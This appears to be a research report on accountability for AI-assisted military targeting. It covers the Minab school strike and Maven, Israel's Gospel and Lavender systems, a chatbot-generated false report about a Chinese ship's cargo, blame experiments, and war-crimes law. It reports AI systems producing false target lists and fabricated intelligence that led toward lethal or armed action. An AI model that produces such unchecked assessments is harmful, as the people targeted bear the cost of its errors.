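Bryant has an obvious reason to defend his old office, and the error was older than the cuts. The analyst made the remark about the school in 2019, and the record stayed wrong through the roughly two years when the centre was working normally. More staff might have missed the error again, but this school had a website and a painted playground, so a team updating lists of schools would have had a fair chance of finding it. The cuts probably did not cause the error, but they removed people whose job was to catch it.

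They also matter for accountability because a named official made the choice and can explain it. Nobody needs access to a model or a secret log to ask Hegseth why Central Command had one person working on civilian harm at the start of a major air campaign.

### An inquiry that stayed inside the Pentagon

Some military staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Cooper ordered an investigation, and the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted a report in April, which Central Command then kept for further review.

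Normally, DIA analysts would also have carried out a third stage of assessment, going through all the satellite images and other intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. One of CNN's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

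A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage so that people with no part in the strike would examine it, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. This is reasonable, particularly if the DIA was responsible for the outdated record. But it does not explain why Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers when other commanders were still bombing Iran and could have learned from them.

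Twenty-five Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper on 13 July, demanding the full report, a public version, a briefing and a plan to prevent such errors, all by 20 July. They asked about databases, vetting, staff and training but did not mention AI or Maven. By then, press reports had given them more specific failures to ask about than the House Democrats had in March. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, had also said Congress had not received enough information.

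The deadline passed without a public report. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". It assigned responsibility to the United States without waiting to learn what Maven had done. But the mission cannot compel American officials to testify, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its findings.

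Congress could soon press harder for answers. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control next year. After the invasion of Iraq, the Senate's report on what leaders had said about the intelligence came out only once the opposition held the majority. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Democrats are preparing to investigate Palantir's government contracts. The company has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes its new focus on protecting civilians. However, an inquiry into Palantir's contracts could focus more on the company than on the officers who approved the target.

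### The four questions

1. What did officials say had gone wrong? In public, they have said almost nothing. Trump's remark in July that old intelligence was a possible cause is the closest any senior official appears to have come to an explanation, and he weakened it by questioning whether the evidence was real. After Belgrade, by contrast, the defence secretary and the CIA director admitted the error within a day.

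2. Whom or what did they blame? Trump blamed Iran, then said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Other senior officials blamed no one for the strike while the inquiry continued. The claims about intelligence, commanders and AI came from unnamed officials, former officials, companies and critics. So far, this supports neither the fear that officials will hide behind AI nor the expectation that they will blame it as they once blamed the CIA.

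3. Who suffered a penalty? The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any. Kruse's dismissal followed the earlier dispute over the nuclear sites. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeat in November, but voters were judging the whole war, not one strike.

4. Did the government publish its findings? It had not done so by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. The military admitted its error in Kabul within three weeks and released its report on Kunduz after about seven months. Hegseth said in June that the Minab report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", while Trump has doubted that a conclusive report is possible. The leaks suggest otherwise. Investigators found a remark that one analyst had entered in a separate tool seven years earlier, and they identified failures at several later steps.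 Secrecy, rather than the complexity of the software, seems to be the main reason that nobody outside the government can say who was responsible.

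## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and a false report about a Chinese ship

In Minab, people had failed to correct a record, and Maven passed the mistake along. In two other cases, AI reportedly produced the assessment. Israeli software estimated which people in Gaza were militants, and an American analyst used a chatbot to identify a Chinese ship's cargo. Intelligence analysts used to make both kinds of assessment, so these cases are closer to the Iraq weapons claims, where the assessment itself was wrong.

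### What Gospel and Lavender reportedly do

Most of what the public knows about the Israeli systems comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine. The two main systems he describes are Gospel, which recommends buildings that militants may be using as targets, and Lavender, which lists people who may be militants.

Israel used Gospel before the war that began with Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that year that intelligence staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, the new system found 100 in a day, and Israeli forces attacked about half of them.

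Abraham's article *Lavender* (2024) relies on six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the software had learned the habits of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. Belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. People then decided how high a score made someone a target.

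The article's three best-known figures are easy to misread:

| Figure | What the officers said | What it does not mean |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | Lavender marked up to this many people as suspected militants early in the war | That forces attacked or killed all of them |
| 20 seconds | Officers typically spent about this long on a target before authorising a strike | That every target got so little attention, since the figure comes from a few officers' memories |
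| 10% | Staff checked several hundred names and found that about this share were wrong | That one strike in ten hit the wrong person |

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is N × e in the error calculation, the number of errors before anyone reviews the names. According to the officers, reviewers mostly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would catch almost none of the men the software had wrongly marked.

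The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after seeing the result of the check. By their account, whoever gave that approval knew roughly how often the list was wrong, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the errors.

The officers also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system in a day, without being told to, because the number of attacks had fallen. The officer later thought that senior people should have been making such serious decisions.

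Some of the harm came from the army's decision about how many civilian deaths to accept, which had nothing to do with software. Abraham's sources said the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed that day. If Lavender marked the wrong man and a bomb killed his family too, the software might explain why forces attacked him but not why they accepted the other deaths.

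### The army's reply and what has come out since

The Israeli military responded in a statement that The Guardian published the same day as Abraham's article. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being in it did not make a person a lawful target. It called information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said the army's directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

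Part of the army's reply is hard to reconcile with what the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told a conference at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He described software that starts from known militants and looks for people who resemble them, though he also stressed that people make the decisions. The rest of the reply and Abraham's account could both be right even though they seem to conflict, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did.

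The army's reply also implies that people, rather than the machine, are responsible for errors. If analysts must check every target themselves, an analyst who approved a wrong one after 20 seconds broke the rules, and perhaps so did a commander who expected such quick approval, so the army would have people to discipline. The army has not said how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected. Either figure would help settle the dispute more than a description of the rules.

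Later reporting has supported the claim that such systems make mistakes, though not the 10% figure. In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a system had added a list of at least 1,000 school pupils due to sit an exam to the files of several possible militants, apparently because the list was titled "finals". The files held no other incriminating evidence, and the officer said he caught the mistake. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that an internal audit had found weaknesses in software for processing Arabic. The army told the newspaper that AI had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch examined Gospel and Lavender in 2024 and concluded that they relied on faulty data and could lead to unlawful attacks.

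No outside investigator is known to have tested Lavender's error rate, and nobody has publicly traced a particular death to a mistake by Lavender or Gospel. The army could probably do so from its own records, if it kept them.

The army also does not appear to have penalised anyone for an error involving either system. Yossi Sariel commanded Unit 8200, the unit most closely associated with these tools, and had written a book in favour of combining human and machine intelligence. He announced his resignation in September 2024, but he was taking responsibility for the unit's failure to warn of the 7 October attack, in which most of the victims were Israelis.

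In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. This was the closest thing to an outside sanction, but it was a response to mass surveillance rather than to mistaken strikes.

### The strike on World Central Kitchen

On 1 April 2024, two days before the Lavender article appeared, an Israeli drone fired at three cars carrying staff of the food charity World Central Kitchen. It hit the cars one after another, within about five minutes, and killed all seven people in them. The dead were one Palestinian, one dual citizen of the United States and Canada, and five people from Britain, Australia and Poland.

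The army blamed people for the strike and did not mention AI. Its investigators said the drone's operators had seen an armed man on an aid lorry that the charity's cars were escorting. The operators then wrongly concluded that gunmen had got into the cars, and one operator apparently mistook a bag for a rifle. The charity had agreed its route with the army, but the operators had not received the plan. The investigators found that the officers had broken the army's procedures.

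Four days after the strike, the army published a summary of these findings and dismissed two officers, a major and a reserve colonel. It reprimanded three more senior commanders, including the general in charge of its Southern Command. World Central Kitchen called for an independent inquiry, saying the army could not credibly investigate itself. The Australian government sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to review the army's investigation. He reported in August that the strike resulted from misidentification and serious failures to follow procedure, and that the army had not knowingly attacked the charity. No criminal charges are publicly known.

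The two cases only weakly support the conclusion that Israeli officers answer for human mistakes but not for mistakes involving AI. They involve the same army in the same week of the same war, which is about as close as the public record gets to a fair comparison, but the victims and the evidence were very different. Several allied governments wanted to know who had killed their citizens, and the charity could supply the time, place and agreed route. A Palestinian family that lost relatives in a strike may not even know whether Lavender had listed one of them.

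The World Central Kitchen case was also exceptional among cases with no known link to AI. In 2025, Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, examined 52 incidents in Gaza and the West Bank that the Israeli military had said it was investigating or would investigate. The military had found no fault or reported no outcome in 46 of them. Most strikes seem to go unpunished whatever the source of the information, so the lack of penalties over Lavender can't be attributed to the software. But the World Central Kitchen case shows that the army could identify those responsible within days when it wanted to.

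### The report about the Chinese ship

The second case involving AI is American and killed nobody. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed it for CNN on 18 September, relying on anonymous sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

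1. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
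3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated in the military.
4. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off.

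One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The claim about war may be an exaggeration, since China might only have protested a boarding. But an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on false grounds would still have been serious.

In Santoro's terms, this looks like a bad system rather than bad data, because the manifest does not seem to have been wrong. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so it is hard to judge how easy the mistake was to make. If the chatbot mistook ordinary machine parts for centrifuge parts, it made the kind of error that human analysts made with Iraq's aluminium tubes, but inventing the components would be a stranger error.

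The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers had no obvious reason to treat it differently from other reports. A human source's lies can reach commanders in the same format, but analysts who write their own reports have to put the reasoning into words and may notice that it is thin, a step this analyst could skip.

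### Who caught the error, and what happened to them

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that the analyst did not notice the mistake. Other people caught it by checking how the analyst had produced the finished report. CNN's account, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), calls them only "officials".

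What prompted the check is not publicly known. If a rule required it, the safeguard worked, though dangerously late, but if somebody merely had a suspicion, the military was lucky. In 1999 an intelligence officer also had doubts about the building in Belgrade, but his phone calls did not stop the bombing.

The officials seem to have traced the error quickly once they tried. They identified the analyst, the tool and the false conclusion before the operation began. This somewhat supports the view that AI errors can be easy to trace, although it is unclear from the sources whether the officials used a log or the analyst told them.

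Blame is harder to assign without knowing which chatbot the analyst used. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) says it was unclear whether it was a commercial product or a government system. The chatbot drew on classified intercepts, which suggests a government system, or at least one with official access. In that case, the people who issued it share responsibility with the analyst. If the analyst put secret material into an ordinary commercial chatbot, the analyst would deserve much more of the blame. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", so the risk of false answers may have been much the same with either.

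The Pentagon's AI principles make its personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement. But according to Schuler, different parts of the military and intelligence agencies follow different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. An analyst can therefore be responsible for checking the output even though no one has defined a sufficient check. One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error since AI tools spread through the government. Repeated errors without a common standard look like a management failure as well as mistakes by analysts.

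No penalty is publicly known for the analyst or for anyone who approved or acted on the report. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Within days, three Democratic senators asked for investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship report and the Minab strike. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting.

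The senators attributed the false report to Special Operations Command Pacific. In CNN's account, the Pacific branch supplied the underlying information, but the analyst worked for Special Operations Command. It is therefore unclear which headquarters should answer for the report. An inspector general could settle this quickly, but no findings appear to have been published.

### The four questions

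| Question | Gaza target lists | World Central Kitchen | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did officials say had gone wrong? | Nothing; the army rejected the main claims | Misidentification, bad decisions and broken procedures | Nothing on the record |
| Whom or what did they blame? | Nobody; they said analysts must check each target | The officers involved and their commanders | Nobody on the record; anonymous sources described the chatbot's error and the analyst's use of it |
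| Who suffered a penalty? | Nobody, as far as is known | Two officers dismissed, three commanders reprimanded | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Did the government publish its findings? | No | A summary, within four days | No |

Neither government has publicly used AI as an excuse or admitted an error that would call for one. Israel's army denied that the software decides anything, and the Pentagon stayed silent. The phrase "AI error" in the ship case came from headlines, including Ynet's and Schuler's. The claim that the Pentagon blamed AI for Minab also came from headlines.

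The ship case also differs from the others because nobody was hurt and the ship sailed on, so there were no bereaved families to demand an inquiry. The public learned of the error about half a year later, only because people who knew about it talked to CNN. Armed forces could learn much from near misses like this one, but such errors are the easiest to keep quiet about, with or without AI.

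## Whether people blame officials less when a machine was involved

Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli army has publicly blamed AI for a mistaken strike, so the cases can't show whether people would accept that excuse. Experiments can partly answer that question. Researchers describe or stage the same harm several times, change who or what contributed to it, and measure how much people blame the person in charge. Many of these experiments involve small sums of money and have nothing to do with war, but they can isolate the effect of a machine, which is impossible in a real case.

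### Letting another person decide

In *Shifting the Blame*, the economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied what happens when one person hands an unpleasant choice to another. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to share. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to A and player B and one point each to the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. Afterwards, one of the other two players could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

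A players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. When A left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating cut A's penalty by about 70%, even though A could have guaranteed a fair split. Many A players seem to have expected this, since 56% of A players delegated when they could be punished, compared with only 17% when they could not. Over ten rounds of the game, delegation became more common, and the punishers did not become stricter about it.

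In another version, A could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Players in role A lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair split and 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Delegating to the die reduced the blame on A, but much less than delegating to a person did.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that helps to explain this. It looks at how much each player's choice raised the probability of the unfair split. If p₀ is the probability before anyone chooses and p₁ is the higher probability after A delegates, then once B has chosen the unfair split:

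A's share of the responsibility = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

In the main experiment, p₀ was about 39% and p₁ was 40%, so A's share of the responsibility was only about 2%. The students were harsher and gave A about a quarter of the punishment that A and B received between them. But the measure does not treat chance as a player, so someone who makes an unfair result more likely by rolling a die bears all the responsibility for it.

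People might treat a targeting system like player B, as a colleague who made the decision, in which case it could take most of the blame away from the officer. Or they might treat it like the die, as a device the officer chose to rely on, in which case the officer should keep more of the blame than one who relied on an analyst.

### Letting a machine decide

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. About half had another participant as their delegate, and the rest had an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the participants did. One randomly chosen answer determined whether a third person received extra money. That person could then raise or cut the pay of whoever had decided whether to delegate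 by up to four euros.

These failures were honest errors, so they resemble a mistaken strike more than the selfish choices in Zurich do. On average, people gave small rewards even after a failure, so a larger reward in the table means more leniency. Ten units were worth one euro.

| Whose error it was | Group with a human delegate | Group with a machine delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 7.29 | 8.53 |
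| The delegate's | 8.26 | 12.96 |

Participants whose algorithm failed received 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more than those who failed by themselves, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A statistically significant gap in one group but not in the other does not show that the two gaps differ, and Feier and colleagues report no direct test of whether they do. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values suggests that a difference this large would appear about one time in five even if the type of delegate did not matter. Participants also did not clearly use the machine to seek protection from blame. 56% delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference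 that could also be due to chance.

People might also behave worse in the first place when they can use a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues found in *Nature* in 2025 that people cheated more for money when they could hand the task to an AI than when they acted themselves. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) explains that people cheated more when they gave the AI a goal or chose its training data than when they had to write explicit rules. With a vague instruction, people don't have to spell out the dishonest act. A general's vague demand for more targets could work the same way, but a general can be just as vague with human staff.

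### Taking advice from a machine

An officer who uses decision-support software still makes the decision, so experiments on advice are more relevant than experiments on delegation. Leib and colleagues collected advice written by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model now well out of date. They then asked 60 people either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, and others read none.

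Finally, a representative sample of 633 Americans judged these choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 points, worth real money, and every point spent took three points from the person they were judging. The table shows the average number of points evaluators spent punishing a selfish choice. They spent 5.41 points when the person had received no advice.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From AI |
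|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from a person or from AI. The sample was large enough to detect a one-point difference in punishment between the two, and the results make a difference of more than about a third of a point unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that the source of the advice did not affect punishment in this setting.

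The evaluators were harsher on people who had ignored good advice. By the same logic, a commander who overrides a warning should get less sympathy, whether it came from an analyst or a database. CNN's sources said senior commanders overrode a warning before the Minab strike.

Leib and colleagues also asked the evaluators to divide responsibility between the person and the adviser, from 0 (all the person's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When the person had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for a human adviser and 35.74 for AI, so evaluators held people who followed AI slightly more responsible. The gap is small, and Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory, but it runs against the idea that people have a better excuse when they follow a machine. They suggest that people see AI as having no intentions of its own and so as less able to share the blame. They also cite research in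 which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advice to algorithmic advice, and officials who think the same way would rather blame the CIA than an AI system such as Maven.

This finding may not apply to mistaken strikes, for two reasons. The advice in the experiment openly urged people to be selfish, so nobody was misled, whereas an officer who acts on a false report has a better excuse. The evaluators also could not punish the adviser, so they may have paid less attention to where the advice came from.

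The contrast with Feier and colleagues' result may be due to chance or to the difference between delegating and taking advice. Someone who delegates a task has no part in the error that follows, while someone who follows advice still makes the choice. An officer who approves a target is formally taking advice, but if the approval takes a few seconds, the officer may be closer to delegating, and observers might judge the officer as someone who delegated.

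### Blame after a military mistake

In an early experiment on autonomous weapons, published in 2015, James Igoe Walsh found that American respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when such a weapon caused harm, but also held its designers and programmers responsible. Adding a machine may therefore give people more people to blame without excusing anyone. Leib and colleagues' scale could not capture this possibility because any responsibility given to the adviser had to come from the person.

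Bertram Malle and colleagues studied a dilemma in which a strike on a terrorist compound might kill a child, while calling it off might allow a terrorist attack. Some respondents judged a human pilot and others judged an AI or an autonomous drone. Respondents applied much the same standards to all three but assigned blame differently. One likely reason is that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, whose approval can justify the pilot's actions, and are less inclined to see a machine that way. These findings concern whoever makes the decision, so they don't show how people judge an official who relied on a machine's advice.

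Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, come closer to the cases examined here. In three survey experiments, they asked a representative sample of Americans about a mistake that killed civilians, and varied how much the military system did by itself. Respondents blamed the drone operator less as the system's autonomy increased. Feier and colleagues cite civilian research in which people also found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans who worked without one.

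These results give some support to the fear that machines protect people from blame, but they concern operators rather than senior officials. An operator with less control over a strike deserves less blame for it, so the respondents may have been fair. They do not seem to have treated the operator as a moral crumple zone, since they blamed operators less when operators had less control. Whether this weakens accountability depends on whom the respondents blamed instead. If they blamed the commander who chose the system, they may have held a more appropriate person responsible.

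### Whether officers defer to AI or feel less responsible

The people who use these systems might also change their behaviour, whatever the public thinks. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

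Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which could be right or wrong, from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers also said whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. Participants could then change their answer.

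In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. For rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice.

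Cadets deferred to an AI about as often as to an analyst, which is the more useful result for accountability. They changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. An officer who behaved like these cadets would be no more bound by the software's advice than by the intelligence staff's. Cadets' beliefs about testing made a larger difference, as they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they believed the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when they did not.

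The comparison between the cadets and the public is less secure. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The test was also done at a computer by cadets, not in a war by experienced officers, and the cadets had no orders to process a thousand targets a day. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures could require personnel to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the fault would lie with senior leaders rather than with the operator's psychology.

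The experiment did not measure whether the cadets felt less responsible for a mistake when an AI had advised them. The available evidence comes from civilians. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people shared a selfish decision with either another person or a machine. Their feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two. Leib and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people felt they shared responsibility to the same extent with an AI adviser as with a human one. Neither result supports the idea that people feel less responsible when they involve a machine instead of another person, but neither study involved life-or-death decisions.

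### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would describe one error and change only the source of the wrong advice. Suppose respondents read that a colonel approved a strike on a warehouse after seeing a report that it held missiles. The report was wrong, and the strike killed 12 workers. The report came from an intelligence analyst in one version and an AI system in the other. Both sources would have the same record of accuracy, and the colonel would have the same time to check. Respondents would say how much they blamed the colonel, the colonel's superiors and whoever supplied the report, and what penalty each deserved. About 400 people per version would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation.

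No published study appears to have done exactly this. The closest ones each lack something:

| Study | Did it compare a human source with AI? | What went wrong | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Yes, as delegates | An honest error cost someone money | Rewards and penalties for the person who delegated |
| Leib and colleagues | Yes, as advisers | A person chose selfishly | Penalties and responsibility |
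| Zwald and colleagues | No, it varied the machine's autonomy | A military mistake killed civilians | Blame for the operator |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, as advisers | A participant misidentified an aircraft | Reliance on the advice, not blame |

Varying what the colonel says afterwards would also be useful, because people may react differently to learning that AI was involved than to hearing an official use it as an excuse. "The AI got it wrong" could sound like an admission that nobody was paying attention, while "the intelligence was wrong" is a familiar explanation that people may accept more easily. A version in which the report came from an outdated database, with no analyst or AI to blame, would match the Minab case more closely.

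Until someone runs such an experiment, Leib and colleagues' study is probably the best guide, because it compares the same advice from two sources, uses a large sample and measures punishment that cost the evaluators money. It suggests that AI advice excuses people about as much as human advice does. Zwald and colleagues' result suggests that this could change as machines take over more of the decision.

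### How far respondents resemble voters, courts and inquiries

Researchers tell respondents that a strike was a mistake, who carried it out and what the machine did, but the public often does not know these things. After Minab, the president denied that the strike was American, and some headlines misreported what officials had said about AI. If officials can keep the facts in doubt, they may not need an excuse that people would accept.

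Voters also have to judge a government as a whole, and a mistaken strike is rarely their main concern. Their views may depend on who the victims were. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that earlier experiments on these weapons relied almost entirely on American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval. Respondents might also be more forgiving of a mistake made while hunting terrorists.

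Opinions about blame may not be very stable either. In January 2026, a month before the war with Iran began, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Support for military AI was lowest for systems that kill without human involvement, but the best predictor of overall support was whether people thought AI in general was beneficial. Jungherr and colleagues argue that most people know little about military AI and judge it by what they think of AI in everyday life. The survey did not cover blame, but if blame depends on the same general attitudes, results from a few years ago may already be out of date.

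In the Zurich and German experiments, the people who had money at stake also decided the punishment. Victims of a mistaken strike almost never have that power. Parents in Minab, for example, can't vote in American elections or dismiss American officers. The evaluators in Leib and colleagues' study are more like the American public in this respect, because they had lost nothing themselves.

Courts are further removed from these surveys, because a judge has to apply a legal test and a high blame rating is not enough to convict someone. Military investigators can read the files and find out who set the workload, while survey respondents have only a one-paragraph story. But after the strikes in Kunduz and Kabul, senior officers decided whether to discipline people in their own commands, and they may be more sympathetic than the public to a colleague who trusted a report. Running the warehouse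 experiment with serving officers, and asking whether they would reprimand the colonel, would therefore be more informative about such cases than another survey of the public.

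## Whether the law excuses reliance on a machine more readily than reliance on an analyst

Suppose a commander approves a missile strike on a building listed as a barracks, and it turns out to be a school. The false entry could have come from an intelligence analyst or an AI system. The written law treats the commander almost the same way in both cases. The cases differ mainly in what a prosecutor could prove and whether there is anyone else to prosecute.

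### Criminal intent and mistake of fact

Under Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person normally commits a crime only with "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. For the crime of attacking civilian buildings, the statute requires that the accused intentionally directed the attack at them.

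Mistake of fact is the defence that the accused wrongly believed something that, if true, would have made the act lawful. Article 32 of the *Rome Statute* allows it only if the mistake negates the intent or knowledge the crime requires, but does not explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who honestly took a school for a barracks did not intend to attack a civilian building, even if a five-minute check would have revealed the error.

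A review of the Belgrade embassy bombing comes close to a precedent for excusing reliance on analysts. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible for the bombing, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The same reasoning would cover leaders misled by software, since it depends on what they knew, whatever the source of the error.

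The answer could change if the false entry was a lie. An analyst who knew the building was a school but recorded it as a barracks could be prosecuted for using the commander as an unwitting instrument. Software that generates the same false entry has no intent, so nobody could be prosecuted for the deception unless someone had tampered with the software. This gap is probably small, because none of the mistaken strikes examined here is known to have involved an analyst who lied.

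Error rates could make the machine a worse excuse than the analyst. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who approves a list like Lavender's after seeing its error rate knows that attacks on civilians will follow in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander did not know which names were wrong, and that every army expects some mistakes. No court appears to have settled this. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

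### The dispute over recklessness

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, and lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for a war crime. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) sets out the case that recklessness is enough. The Red Cross's study of customary law says that people commit war crimes "wilfully", a term it takes to include recklessness. In 2003 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully.

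The US military generally reads "wilfully" as "deliberately". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reads the Rome Statute similarly and argues that even gross negligence would not meet its standard. The disagreement is partly about which law applies, because the Yugoslavia tribunal was not bound by the Rome Statute.

The outcome of this dispute could determine whether anyone committed a crime in Minab. Kumar reports that more than 100 US-based international law experts said in April that the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The UN mission went further in September and found that the attack was indiscriminate, but that finding is not legally binding, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the finding.

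Some lawyers who do not support the US campaign also criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes it, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

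The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty, because the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026), an earlier article, had stated that the charge normally applies to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit. Staff who thought they were aiming at a naval building were not indifferent in that sense, but they may have been indifferent to whether their records were true. The best evidence for this would be the warnings about outdated intelligence that commanders reportedly overrode.

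Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, suggests that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure in the Minab strike was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the people involved either intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. This argument seems more persuasive for recklessness than for intent, because careless people often do not know what they are attacking.

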